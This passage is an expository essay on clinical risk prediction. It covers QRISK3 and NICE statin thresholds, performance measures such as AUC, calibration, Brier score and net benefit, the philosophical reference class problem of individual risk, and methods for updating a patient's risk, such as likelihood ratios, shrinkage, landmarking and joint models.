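# Cohort-level performance and the updated risk of one patient in clinical prediction

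## Clinical risk models and what their performance figures measure

A clinical prediction model is a rule that turns a patient's measured characteristics, such as age, blood pressure or the findings on a scan, into an estimated probability of an outcome. The outcome may already be present, such as a narrowed coronary artery in a woman with chest pain, or it may lie years ahead, such as a stroke in the coming decade. Some models are regression equations that fit on a page, and others are neural networks. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) reported more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the prognosis of covid-19, and noted that very few reach routine use. An AI tool that predicts heart attack risk up to a decade in advance did gain approval for use in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) in December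 2026, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI technology that predicts heart attacks approved for NHS use* (2026).

Researchers judge a clinical risk model by its cohort-level performance, meaning any measure of quality computed over a group of patients, but doctors use the model on one patient at a time. A model can do well on every standard measure without showing what to do for a particular patient. To understand why, we need to look carefully at what each measure averages.

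### QRISK and the patients behind it

QRISK is the family of models that general practitioners in England use to estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease. The first version appeared in 2007 and the current one, QRISK3, in 2017. QRISK3 estimates the probability that a person without cardiovascular disease will develop coronary heart disease or have an ischaemic stroke or a transient ischaemic attack (a brief, stroke-like episode) within ten years. Its inputs include age, sex, ethnicity, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol, body mass index, certain diagnoses and drugs, and a deprivation score based on the patient's postcode.

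The developers used the records of 7.89 million people aged 25 to 84 at 981 general practices. None had cardiovascular disease or a statin prescription at the outset, and the records showed who later had a cardiovascular event and when. The developers fitted one Cox model for women and another for men. In a Cox model, each characteristic multiplies the rate of events by a factor, and fitting the model means finding the factors that best match the recorded events. For a woman of the cohort's average age, the factor for heavy smoking was about 2.3 compared with not smoking. The final equation combines a patient's factors with a baseline rate and converts the result into a ten-year probability.

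That probability is the individual risk estimate: the expected event rate among patients with the same predictor values. A score of 12% means that of 100 people with these characteristics, about 12 should have an event within ten years. (Whether 12% is also in some sense the patient's own risk depends on which group of similar patients one picks, the so-called reference class problem.)

A model nearly always performs better on the patients it was fitted to than on new ones because it picks up chance patterns along with real ones, a problem called overfitting. Collins and colleagues showed how severe this can be by drawing samples of different sizes from a trial of 20,207 injured patients. They fitted a model for death within 28 days to each sample, using four real predictors and ten that were pure noise. They measured how well each model ranked patients by risk using the AUC, which is 0.5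 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. In small samples, the apparent AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, while a model fitted to all the patients had an AUC of 0.815.

Internal validation estimates this optimism and corrects for it. In the bootstrap version, the researcher draws a sample of the same size from the original patients, with replacement, and repeats the whole model-building procedure on it. The researcher then compares the new model's performance on that sample with its performance on the original data. The average drop over about 500 repetitions is the estimate of the optimism, which the researcher subtracts from the apparent performance. External validation tests the finished model on patients from another place or period.

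QRISK3's developers tested it on 2.67 million patients at 328 further practices, which they had set aside at random from the same database. Collins and colleagues sharply criticise random splits because the two halves are not usefully independent and small studies can't spare the data. The lost data hardly matters with millions of patients, but a random split mainly tests for overfitting and gives little evidence of how the model will perform on a different sort of patient. In UK Biobank, a large research cohort of volunteers, QRISK3 overestimated risk by as much as 20%, particularly in older participants, according to a summary in Primary Care Notebook. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) concludes that a good validation result describes one setting at one time, because patients and measurement practices differ between hospitals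 and change over the years.

### From an estimate to a decision

To decide whether to treat a patient whose estimated risk is 12%, a doctor also needs a decision threshold, the risk at or above which the treatment is the better choice.

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance for the NHS, sets the risk threshold for statins. Its *Recommendations* on cardiovascular disease, in force in 2026, advise doctors to use QRISK3 for people aged 25 to 84 and to offer a daily 20 mg tablet of atorvastatin to those whose ten-year score is 10% or more. The same threshold applies where a practice's software still runs QRISK2. NICE's *Update information* (2023) records that in October 2025 the institute removed its reference to the online version of QRISK3 because health professionals should not use that version for direct patient care. The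 calculation does not apply to people with type 1 diabetes, chronic kidney disease or inherited high cholesterol, whom NICE already regards as being at high risk.

The 10% figure is a threshold for offering a statin. NICE recommends an informed discussion first, and since 2023 it has told doctors not to rule out a statin below 10% if the patient wants one or if the score may underestimate their risk. Surgeries can apply the threshold more rigidly. The magazine Significance describes a 67-year-old woman in west London with normal cholesterol and a QRISK3 score of 12.1%, whose surgery routinely prescribed statins above 10%. With a different postcode and everything else the same, her score could have been below 10%.

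Where should a threshold lie? Suppose that treating a patient who would otherwise have the event brings an average benefit B, and that treating a patient who would never have had it does an average harm H, counting side effects, cost and bother. For a patient with risk p, treatment is worth it when p × B is at least (1 − p) × H. At the threshold t the two sides are equal, which gives

t / (1 − t) = H / B

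The threshold odds equal harm divided by benefit. A threshold of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, so anyone who applies it purely to weigh harm against benefit is treating the benefit to one person who needed the drug as worth the harm to nine who did not. A threshold of 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. The benefit B is smaller than the full value of avoiding an event, since no drug prevents every event. NICE estimated that if 1,000 people with a 5% risk take a statin, about 20 of the 50 or so who would otherwise have heart disease or a stroke will avoid it, as Pulse Today reported when the current guidance was in draft.

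NICE's committee had evidence that statins are cost effective below a ten-year risk of 10% too. It kept the 10% threshold because only about half of the people above it were taking a lipid-lowering drug, and it thought that raising this share would do more good than lowering the threshold. The English figure therefore does not reflect a considered 1-to-9 ratio. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *New guidelines expand use of drugs to lower cholesterol*, reports that this year's US guideline recommends drug treatment from a ten-year risk of 5% and considers it from 3%. The two countries use different risk equations, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but for a person whose risk is 7%, treatment would be recommended in the US and at most an option in England.

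### Discrimination

Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher estimates to patients who have the event than to patients who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve; many medical papers call it the C statistic. Write pᵢ for patient i's estimate and yᵢ for the outcome, with 1 for an event and 0 for none. Then

AUC = P(pᵢ > pⱼ, given yᵢ = 1 and yⱼ = 0)

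with ties counting one half. The average here runs over pairs, each with one patient who had the event and one who did not. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Is the new model better?*, call the AUC a retrospective measure for this reason, since it takes as given the outcomes that nobody knows when the patient is in the room. A doctor never has to decide which of two such patients is the one who will fall ill.

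The AUC depends only on the order of the risk estimates. Halving every estimate would leave it unchanged, though the advice to patients would be badly wrong. Something similar happened with EuroSCORE, a model for the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of the period, 4.1% of patients died, against an average estimate of 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died, but the average estimate had risen to 7.6%. The AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 over the period, with no systematic decline.

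The AUC also depends on who is in the cohort. A 30-year-old and an 80-year-old are easy to tell apart, so a cohort with many such pairs yields a high AUC. Across ages 25 to 84, QRISK3 reached 0.88 in women and 0.86 in men, using a version of the AUC that allows for patients who leave before ten years are up. Among people with type 2 diabetes, who resemble one another more, it reached 0.70 in both sexes. The AUC also varied between general practices, and the developers' 95% prediction interval for women in a new practice ran from 0.79 to 0.96. NICE's committee considered figures like these and still concluded that no tool is very good at separating those who will have an event from those who won't. That conclusion is compatible with a high AUC, because nine in ten people with a score of 10% will have no event even if the score is exactly right.

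### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between estimated risks and observed event rates in groups of patients, and its strictness depends on how the patients are grouped. When the whole cohort is treated as one group, calibration requires only that the mean estimated risk equal the overall event rate. In the QRISK3 validation practices, the mean estimated ten-year risk for women was 4.7% and the observed risk was 5.8%; for men, the figures were 6.4% and 7.5%.

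Calibration by estimated risk is stricter. Among all patients who receive the estimate r, a proportion r should have the event:

P(y = 1, given p = r) = r, for every r

Researchers check calibration by plotting observed rates against estimated risks, or more crudely by comparing the two within tenths of estimated risk. They often also report a calibration slope, which they get by regressing the outcomes on the log odds of the estimates. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the estimates are too extreme, too high for patients at high risk and too low for those at low risk. The slope and the plot do not always agree. In *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*, Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues compared QRISK3 with a proposed successor, QR4. In English women they report a slope of 1.00 for QRISK3 and 0.87 for QR4, which favours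 the older model. Yet from their plots they describe QR4 as well calibrated and QRISK3 as over-predicting at the high end of risk.

Calibration by subgroup means that estimated risks match observed event rates within groups defined by characteristics such as ethnicity or a diagnosis. A model can be well calibrated on average and across levels of estimated risk but poorly calibrated within such a group. QRISK3, an example discussed in NICE's guidance, has a single category for severe mental illness, and a high proportion of the patients in it had moderate or severe depression. The committee thought that these patients have a lower cardiovascular risk than people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, so an estimate that is right for the category as a whole may be too low for a patient with schizophrenia. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) put "strong" calibration,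 which holds for every combination of predictor values, at the top of their hierarchy and call it utopian.

The same paper has perhaps the clearest example of why calibration matters for decisions. In an external validation on two million British patients, the version of the Framingham equation that NICE then used discriminated very slightly better than an early version of QRISK2, with an AUC of 0.776 compared with 0.771. But Framingham overestimated risk. At the 20% threshold customary at the time, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

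### Brier score and net benefit

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between estimate and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each patient's estimated risk and their outcome, coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and poor ranking and poor calibration both raise the score. A patient with an estimate of 20% adds 0.64 to the sum if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. Neither number shows whether 20% was a good estimate for that patient, and only the total over many patients is informative about the model. The score also depends on how common the event is. If a fraction π of patients have the event, a model that gives everyone the estimate π scores π(1 − π), which is close to zero for a rare event even though the model doesn't distinguish between patients. Some researchers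 therefore report a scaled version, 1 − (Brier score)/[π(1 − π)], which is 0 for such a model and 1 for a perfect one.

AUC and the scaled Brier score average over different things, so they can rank two models in opposite orders. Zhou and colleagues compared two models for ovarian failure after childhood cancer in 875 survivors, of whom 50 had the condition. One model used the prescribed radiation dose, and the other used a costlier reconstruction of the dose that reached the ovaries. The prescribed-dose model had a slightly higher AUC (0.96 against 0.94) but a much lower scaled Brier score (0.23 against 0.50). The difference lay largely among patients at high estimated risk. The ovarian-dose model put 37 women at a risk of 50% or more, and 30 of them had ovarian failure. The prescribed-dose model put 13 women in that range, and 6 of them had ovarian failure.

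None of the measures so far takes any account of what a doctor does with the estimate. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, list clinical usefulness next to predictive performance among the things that an external validation should evaluate, and a common way to put a number on it is net benefit. Fix a threshold t, and suppose that doctors treat everyone at or above it. The true positives (TP) are the treated patients who would have the event, and the false positives (FP) are the treated patients who would not. Then

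Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Net benefit is an average over all n patients, where an untreated patient counts as zero, a true positive as one, and a false positive as minus the threshold odds (harm divided by benefit). A net benefit of 0.05 is equivalent to finding 5 true positives per 100 patients with no false positives. The natural comparisons are with treating nobody, which scores zero, and with treating everybody. Since the figure holds for only one threshold, researchers usually plot it over a range of thresholds as a decision curve. The calculation applies the same harm-to-benefit ratio to every patient, regardless of their own views on treatment.

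### Two models with the same figures

An invented cohort of 400 patients illustrates what these averages do not determine. There are two yes/no predictors, and each of their four combinations occurs in 100 patients. Model A uses only the first predictor and model B only the second.

| Predictors present | Patients | Events | Event rate | Estimate from A | Estimate from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
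| Neither | 100 | 5 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| First only | 100 | 15 | 15% | 20% | 10% |
| Second only | 100 | 15 | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Both | 100 | 25 | 25% | 20% | 20% |

Of the 200 patients with the first predictor, 15 + 25 = 40 have the event, so Model A's estimate for them is 20%. Of the 200 without it, 5 + 15 = 20 have the event, so the estimate is 10%. Model B's estimates are calculated the same way from the second predictor. Both models are calibrated on average, because the mean estimate and the overall event rate are both 15%. They are also calibrated by estimated risk, because the event rate is exactly 10% among patients with an estimate of 10% and 20% among those with an estimate of 20%.

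The two models' other figures also match. In each model, 40 of the 60 patients with events and 160 of the 340 without have the higher estimate. A random patient with the event therefore has a higher estimate than a random patient without it with probability (40/60) × (180/340), or 0.353. Ties have a probability of 0.490 and count half, so the AUC is 0.598. The Brier score is the average of 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.2 × 0.8, which is 0.125, compared with 0.1275 for a model that gives everyone 15%. Both models are weak but contain a little real information. At a threshold of 12%, the net benefit of each is 40/400 − (160/400) × (0.12/0.88), or 0.045, compared with 0.034 for treating everybody.

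Models A and B have identical performance figures, so a hospital could not use those figures to choose between them. For a patient who has the first predictor but not the second, model A gives a risk of 20% and model B gives 10%. With a treatment threshold of 12%, a doctor would treat this patient if using model A but not if using model B. The two models lead to opposite decisions for every patient with exactly one of the two predictors, which is 200 of the 400 patients.

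The event rate given both predictors is 15% for this patient, which favours treatment at a 12% threshold, as A's estimate did. This does not make A the better model, because for a patient with only the second predictor, B's estimate favours the correct decision. At a 17% threshold, B is right for the first patient and A for the second. Each model's estimate is five percentage points away from the rate given both predictors for every patient in the cohort. These errors cancel within each group of patients who share an estimate, so calibration by estimated risk cannot detect them. Calibration by subgroup can, if someone has recorded the other predictor. For example, among the 200 patients with the second predictor, A's estimates average 15%, but 20% have the event.

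A model that used both predictors would do better on every measure, with an AUC of 0.65, a Brier score of 0.1225 and a net benefit of 0.054 at the 12% threshold. But an unmeasured predictor might further divide the patients with a predicted risk of 15% into groups with different risks, and no real model includes every relevant predictor. Real models also disagree about individual patients. In England, the C statistics of QRISK3 and QR4 differ by no more than 0.002 in either sex, yet the two models place 84,700 people, 2.6% of the validation cohort, on opposite sides of the 10% threshold.

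An AUC of 0.60 or a net benefit of 0.045 describes the 400 patients as a group, and it holds equally for A and B. The doctor decides about a statin for one patient, using the measurements available on the day of the appointment.

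## Whether a single patient has a true risk

If one model estimates a patient's risk at 20% and another at 10%, she may want to know which figure is her real risk. In the invented cohort of 400 patients, both figures were correct because each was the event rate in a group of 200 that included her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and they disagree about whether a patient has any risk of her own beyond the rates in such groups. The answer affects what a doctor means by "your risk is 12%" and whether a margin of error around that figure makes sense.

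### One patient in many classes

The problem follows from three premises: a risk figure is an event rate in some class of people, a patient belongs to many classes with different rates, and the data alone do not single out one class as the right one for her. The data therefore do not settle her risk until somebody chooses a class, and another choice could have given a different number.

The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in 1876, using the chance that John Smith, an Englishman aged fifty with consumption (tuberculosis), would live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to the class of Englishmen aged fifty, the class of people with consumption and indefinitely many others, and death rates differ among these classes. In the twentieth century, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this the reference class problem and advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics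 exist.

Choosing the narrowest class works when the classes nest inside one another. If there are figures for women, for women over 60 and for women over 60 who smoke, a 65-year-old woman who smokes belongs in the last group. The rule gives no answer when classes only overlap. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, imagines a woman from a population in which 3% have a heart attack, who may also have diabetes, smoke or be an athlete. Suppose her doctor has a rate for people with diabetes and a rate for athletes, but none for athletes with diabetes. Neither class is narrower than the other, and averaging the two rates would be a guess. Devanesan compares this to a patient who takes two drugs that researchers have only studied separately. The effects may add up, cancel out or become harmful, and the separate figures do not show which.

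A class rate is easily mistaken for a personal one. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, who wrote in 2013 that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87% because she carried a faulty BRCA1 gene. She added that the risk is different for each woman. The number apparently came from the website of a genetics company, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. Taking her age or family history into account as well would have put her in a different class, probably with a different rate.

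Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem remains even if a risk is not defined as a rate. In his view, every interpretation of probability that is informative enough to guide decisions has its own version of the problem, and the interpretations that escape it give no guidance. He suggests treating probability as conditional from the start, so that a stroke has one probability given some facts and another given different facts, but no probability independent of any facts. This removes the question of which number is the real one, but the doctor must still decide which facts to condition on.

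### Propensities and degrees of belief

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in 1959 that a probability is a physical propensity. On this view, a patient's body and circumstances have a certain tendency to produce a stroke, much as arsenic has a tendency to kill whoever eats it. The patient then has a true risk, even if nobody can measure it. Fuller argues in *Epidemiological Evidence* that medicine usually understands a patient's risk this way, and that the view faces serious problems.

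The most obvious objection is that propensities cannot be measured. If 3% of a population have a heart attack, every member may have had a propensity of 3%, or 3% of them may have been certain to have a heart attack and the rest certain not to. Doctors cannot tell which by counting heart attacks. A more technical objection is called Humphreys's paradox. Given the probability of a stroke in people with high blood pressure, and how common each condition is, one can calculate the probability that a person who has just had a stroke had high blood pressure last year. But a stroke today has no tendency to produce high blood pressure last year, so at least some probabilities cannot be propensities.

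Fuller proposes interpreting the patient's risk as a credence, or degree of belief. The standard way to measure a credence is by betting. Someone with a credence of 10% in a stroke would pay up to 10p for a ticket worth £1 if the stroke happens. A doctor who knows nothing about a patient except that 3% of her class have heart attacks should have a credence of 3%, whatever the patient's propensity.

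Devanesan agrees about that case but thinks it is the easy one. A rational credence has to reflect everything the doctor knows. A doctor who knows the rates in several of the patient's classes must combine them, and calling the result a belief does not help with that. If beliefs only have to be coherent, a person may be 99% confident that the sun will explode tomorrow, as long as they give 1% to the alternative. Such beliefs are useless for choosing a treatment. If beliefs must also fit the evidence, the doctor again has to choose a class, because much of that evidence consists of rates in classes. Devanesan argues that credences should track single-case propensities, which depend on the particular conditions that generate the outcome. This seems a fair reply to Fuller, though it does not make the propensities easier to measure.

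The remaining answer is to give up the idea of individual risk and speak only of risk in groups. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, write that "truly individual risks do not exist". Their reason is the reference class problem. A patient belongs to an infinite number of subgroups, and the choice of predictors determines which one she is placed in. Whether their conclusion follows depends partly on how much we can learn about one person from group data.

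### From the group to the individual and back

Dawid, a statistician, reasons both from the group to the individual and from the individual to the group. In the first direction, he asks for the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. The usual procedure is to pick some background variables, such as age, sex and smoking, find the people who match Sam on them, and use their death rate. That rate is Sam's own risk only if the chosen variables capture everything relevant about him. Someone who thinks of probability as belief needs a weaker condition, called exchangeability, which requires that they have no information that gives them reason to treat Sam differently from the others in the group. A doctor who has met Sam will usually have such information.

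Going from the individual to the group, Dawid starts with a forecaster who gives every person in a long series a probability, and asks what the outcomes can reveal about the forecasts. The weakest test is calibration on average. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain will pass. The same forecaster fails once somebody looks only at the odd days, on which it always rains. The strictest test requires calibration in every subset that anyone could pick out using the information the forecaster had at the time. Call that information H, and suppose that two forecasters both rely on H alone and both pass every such test. If pₖ and qₖ are their forecasts for person k, Dawid proved that

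pₖ − qₖ → 0 as k increases

Group frequencies therefore nearly determine individual risks, even if we do not assume that true risks exist. They do not fully determine them, because the result holds only in the limit. One could change the forecasts for any finite number of patients and the full set would still pass every test, so the tests do not determine any single patient's risk. There is also no general method for producing forecasts that are sure to pass.

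These risks are relative to H. With more detailed information, the forecasts for people who all had a 40% risk under H will spread out but still average 40%. Likewise, in the invented cohort, one model's 20% was the average of a 15% rate and a 25% rate. A risk between 0 and 1 is therefore legitimate even if the patient's fate is already fixed, as long as the forecaster lacks the facts that fix it.

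### When the class shrinks to one patient

Each extra predictor makes the reference class smaller and more like the patient. Eventually the class contains only that patient, and its event rate is either 0 or 1. No one knows which until the ten-year prediction period ends.

Reichenbach's rule rules out narrowing the reference class to a single patient, because a class of one has no reliable statistics, but it doesn't specify how many patients are enough. On the propensity view, someone can still hold that the patient's risk was 30% all along, unless the world is deterministic, in which case the risk was 0 or 1 and the 30% reflected ignorance. Treating probability as a degree of belief works best here, because a doctor can be 30% confident about a unique event. However, once the class contains only that patient, there are no matching patients to check the belief against.

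Dawid considers whether the rates might settle at some value, which he calls the "deep" risk, before the class runs out of patients. He sees no clear reason why they should and little evidence that they do. Such evidence would be hard to collect because so few matching patients remain. He has some sympathy with the reply that nobody ever meant information quite so detailed. Perhaps the chance of heads does settle near a half for any reasonable description of a coin toss, but he does not think this justifies assuming that Sam's risk of death settles too.

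The shrinking class also complicates the common distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Barreñada and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the inherent randomness of the event, so two patients with identical predictor values in the best possible model may still have different outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about what that best model is. Data from more patients can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. However, the line between them depends on which predictors the best model is allowed to use. Differences in outcome that look like chance given age and blood pressure may be partly predictable once the model includes a scan.

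The event rate of the class becomes too imprecise to use long before the class shrinks to one patient. The standard error of a rate p observed in n patients is √(p(1 − p)/n). Suppose the 7.89 million records used to develop QRISK3 were sorted by yes/no characteristics, each of which split every group in half. After 16 characteristics, a group would contain about 120 patients, and an observed rate of 10% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 15%. That interval is too wide to determine whether a patient is above or below the English statin threshold. After 23 characteristics, each group would contain, on average, less than one patient.

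Regression models avoid this problem by making assumptions. QRISK3's factors come from the whole cohort, not from the few women who share all of a patient's characteristics, so her estimate is only as good as the assumption that the factors multiply. Dawid describes a choice between incisive forecasts, which use deep information about a person, and robust forecasts, which use less and so have a better chance of being valid. He thinks sacrificing incisiveness may well be worthwhile in court, and that a statute could even list the characteristics to use. A person with unusual circumstances might then appeal, but would have to argue that those circumstances matter.

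### Margins of error for one person

Psychiatrists and courts use statistical tests to estimate how likely an offender is to be violent again. Like clinical prediction models, these tests are based on the outcomes of earlier groups. In *Authors' reply*, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) asked how precisely such tests estimate risk in individual cases, given that people's lives may depend on the result, and answered that the margins of error are enormous.

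Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, examine how Hart and colleagues concluded that a widely used violence risk test was virtually meaningless for individuals. In one of the test's score categories, 41 of 116 offenders (35%) were violent again. A standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 44% for the rate in that category. To find the margin for a single offender, Hart and colleagues kept the 35% but replaced the 116 in the formula with 1, which widened the interval to between 3% and 91%.

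Imrey and Dawid reject the calculation. A sample of one offender contains either one reoffender or none, so the observed rate cannot be 0.35. The formula is also unreliable for such small samples. If the true risk is 20%, the interval misses it whenever the one person reoffends, so an interval that should contain the true risk 95% of the time contains it only 80% of the time. Most importantly, the formula estimates the rate in the category, whatever the sample size. An interval for something specific to this offender would need information about how this offender differs from the rest.

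Hart and colleagues illustrated their method with a card game in which the player wins unless the card is a diamond. They calculated an interval for the player's winning rate of 74% to 76% over 10,000 deals, and of 12% to 99% for one deal. But the chance of winning a single deal is exactly 75%, so the player is certain of the risk despite being very unsure of the outcome. Dawid points out that the success rate on one deal can only be 0 or 100%, which no interval usefully describes.

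Imrey and Dawid show that no formula can determine how individual risks vary within a group if each person's outcome is observed only once. For example, everybody in one population might have a 60% risk of reoffending, while in another, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and 40% are certain not to. If two people are drawn at random from either population, the chance that both reoffend is 0.36, the chance that exactly one does is 0.48, and the chance that neither does is 0.16. The probabilities would still match between the populations in a sample of a million people.

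Repeated outcomes can distinguish people whose outcome is fixed from people who each have a 60% risk. Over five observations, the first group would have the same result every time, while the second would mostly have a mixture. Repeated observation is impossible for death and undesirable for violence, but it is realistic for migraine or epileptic seizures. Suppose a patient has seizures in 12 of 40 weeks. If her risk is stable and the weeks are independent, her weekly risk is about 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 45%. This interval describes her own risk because all the data come from her.

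Dawid describes an urn with one red and one green ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red draws eventually settles at a value that is equally likely, at the start, to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, and that depends largely on the early draws. If each seizure similarly made the next one more likely, a patient's risk would not be stable, and her long-run seizure rate would not be a risk that she had from the beginning.

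A confidence interval around a ten-year cardiovascular risk is meaningful as a range for the average risk among people with the same predictor values, but the data cannot support reading it as a range for the patient's own risk. Imrey and Dawid do not rebut other criticisms of the violence tests, including small samples, possible discrimination and doubtful performance in new populations.

### What the different views have in common

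Barreñada and colleagues claim that truly individual risks do not exist. This is right about what prediction models provide, which is always a rate in a group, but it goes too far as a conclusion from the reference class problem. The premises imply only that the data do not identify one number as the patient's risk, and Devanesan can accept this while holding that the patient has a propensity. The patient with seizures is another difficulty for the claim, at least if her risk is stable. Dawid, however, comes close to agreeing with it. He objects to judging forecasts by how well they estimate objective individual risks because "there are no such things", although he thinks abandoning the concept altogether is too extreme.

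No outcome data could settle this dispute for an event that a patient can have only once, but a doctor rarely needs to settle it. For example, a man with schizophrenia might have a QRISK3 score of 9%. NICE's committee suspected that the model's broad category for severe mental illness makes such scores too low. A follower of Reichenbach will want a narrower reference class for the man. Someone who believes in propensities will regard the diagnosis as one of the conditions that produce his risk, and someone who thinks in credences will insist on using all the evidence. Barreñada and colleagues deny that he has a risk of his own, but they can still prefer the rate in a group that resembles him more closely. All of them should regard 9% as less well informed than an estimate that made proper use of the diagnosis, and should want the diagnosis considered in the decision about a statin.

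How far to raise the estimate is harder to decide and requires data on people with schizophrenia. Dawid warns that practitioners are often very confident in clinical judgements that are far from valid. But a doctor who regularly adjusts scores this way can record the adjusted figures, and after enough patients and years, somebody can compare them with the patients' outcomes.

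## How a patient's risk is updated as new measurements arrive

A man with a QRISK3 score of 9% returns a year later with higher blood pressure, and his doctor calculates a new score. This is risk updating, in which the equation stays the same and new information about a patient changes his estimate. Model updating changes the equation itself. For example, recalibrating EuroSCORE, which had come to overestimate deaths after heart surgery, would have lowered the estimates for thousands of patients without any new information about them. If a patient's estimate drops from 12% to 9% between two appointments, the doctor needs to know why, because a drop caused by recalibration doesn't mean the patient is getting better.

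### Adding one result at a time

The simplest kind of risk updating uses a single test result. Bayes' rule gives the new risk most easily in terms of odds, which are the risk divided by one minus the risk:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a test result is its probability in patients who have the event divided by its probability in patients who do not. If 60% of patients with the event test positive, compared with 20% of those without it, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. For a patient with a risk of 10%, a positive result multiplies the odds by 3, from 1 to 9 up to 3 to 9, which is a risk of 25%. If a second test result has a ratio of 0.5, the odds halve to 1.5 to 9 and the risk falls to about 14%.

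Multiplying the two likelihood ratios is correct only if the results are conditionally independent, meaning that the first result does not help predict the second, either among patients who have the event or among those who do not. Medical tests often violate this condition because they detect the same underlying problem. In an example group of 1,000 patients, 100 have the event, and two tests each have a likelihood ratio of 3 when positive.

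| Results | With the event (of 100) | Without the event (of 900) | Event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test positive | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Both positive, tests independent | 36 | 36 | 50% |
| Both positive, tests overlapping | 50 | 120 | 29% |

A doctor who multiplies the ratios will tell every patient with two positive results that the risk is 50%. If the tests overlap as in the last row, the correct risk is 29%. Bayes' rule still works, but the second ratio must be calculated from patients who already have a positive first result. That ratio is (50/60) divided by (120/180), or 1.25, so the second test adds very little.

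Repeated measurements of the same variable are an extreme case of overlapping evidence. Three high blood pressure readings in a month come from the same arteries and perhaps the same faulty cuff, so multiplying their likelihood ratios would count much of the same evidence three times. Methods for repeated measurements therefore usually estimate the patient's underlying level or trend first, then relate that estimate to risk.

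### How far to trust the patient's own readings

Suppose that patients' long-run systolic blood pressures average 130 mmHg and differ between patients with a standard deviation of τ. One patient's readings scatter around that patient's own long-run level with a standard deviation of σ. After n readings, the best estimate of the patient's level is a weighted average:

estimate = w × (patient's mean) + (1 − w) × (population mean)

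w = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

Each mean gets a weight inversely proportional to the variance of its difference from the patient's true level. That variance is σ²/n for the patient's mean and τ² for the population mean.

If τ and σ are both 10 mmHg, one reading gets a weight of 0.5 and the mean of four readings gets 0.8. A patient with a single reading of 160 therefore has an estimated level of 145, and a patient with four readings that average 160 has an estimated level of 154. Statisticians call a patient's deviation from the population average a random effect, which is estimated here as +15 after one reading and +24 after four. If σ is 20 instead, one reading gets a weight of only 0.2.

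Shrinkage towards the average can give a poor estimate for a patient who really is unusual. Across all patients with a first reading of 160, the average true level is 145, so 145 is the estimate for each of them. If one patient's true level is 160, her estimate is 15 too low. But after one reading nobody can distinguish her from the more common patient whose true level is lower and whose reading happened to be high that day. Improving her estimate requires another measurement.

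The formula assumes that the patient's level is stable and that the readings scatter around it independently, with a normal distribution. Illness violates the assumption of a stable level, because a failing kidney or liver makes the level rise or fall over time.

### Landmarking

An estimate also goes out of date as time passes. Suppose a model gives a patient a 95% chance of being free of the event at five years and an 88% chance at ten. If she reaches year five without the event, her risk over the next five years is 1 − 0.88/0.95, or 7.4%, even without any new measurements. Predictions made during follow-up must always condition on the patient having remained event-free up to that point.

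Landmarking does this by fitting a model only to patients who have got this far. A review of the field by He (2023), *Review for Dynamic Prediction in Clinical Survival Analysis*, gives the basic version. The researcher picks a landmark time s, say three years after diagnosis, and removes everyone who has already had the event or left the study. For each remaining patient, the researcher takes the predictor values known at time s, usually the latest readings, and fits a Cox model to the events that come later:

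h(t | s) = h₀(t | s) × exp(β(s) × X(s)), for t ≥ s

Here h is the event rate at time t, h₀ is the baseline rate among patients who reached the landmark, X(s) is the predictor's value at the landmark and β(s) is its weight. Accumulating the rate over the next two years, for example, gives the two-year risk. The researcher repeats these steps at other landmarks, and the doctor uses the model for the time the patient has reached. Since weights fitted separately can vary erratically from one landmark to the next, researchers often pool the landmark data sets and make β(s) change smoothly with s.

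The main advantage of landmarking is that it does not require a model of how blood pressure or creatinine changes over time. However, the basic version treats the latest reading as exact and current, even if it is eight months old and came from an unreliable machine. It also does not use earlier readings unless the researcher adds a summary of them, such as a slope. Fewer patients remain to fit the model at later landmarks. As with most survival methods, the result can be biased if patients leave the study for reasons related to their risk.

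### Joint models

A joint model uses all the readings and allows for their errors. It has one equation for the patient's trajectory and another for the event rate, and it estimates both together. The simplest trajectory is a straight line with a level and a slope for each patient:

yᵢ(t) = mᵢ(t) + εᵢ(t)

mᵢ(t) = (β₀ + b₀ᵢ) + (β₁ + b₁ᵢ) × t

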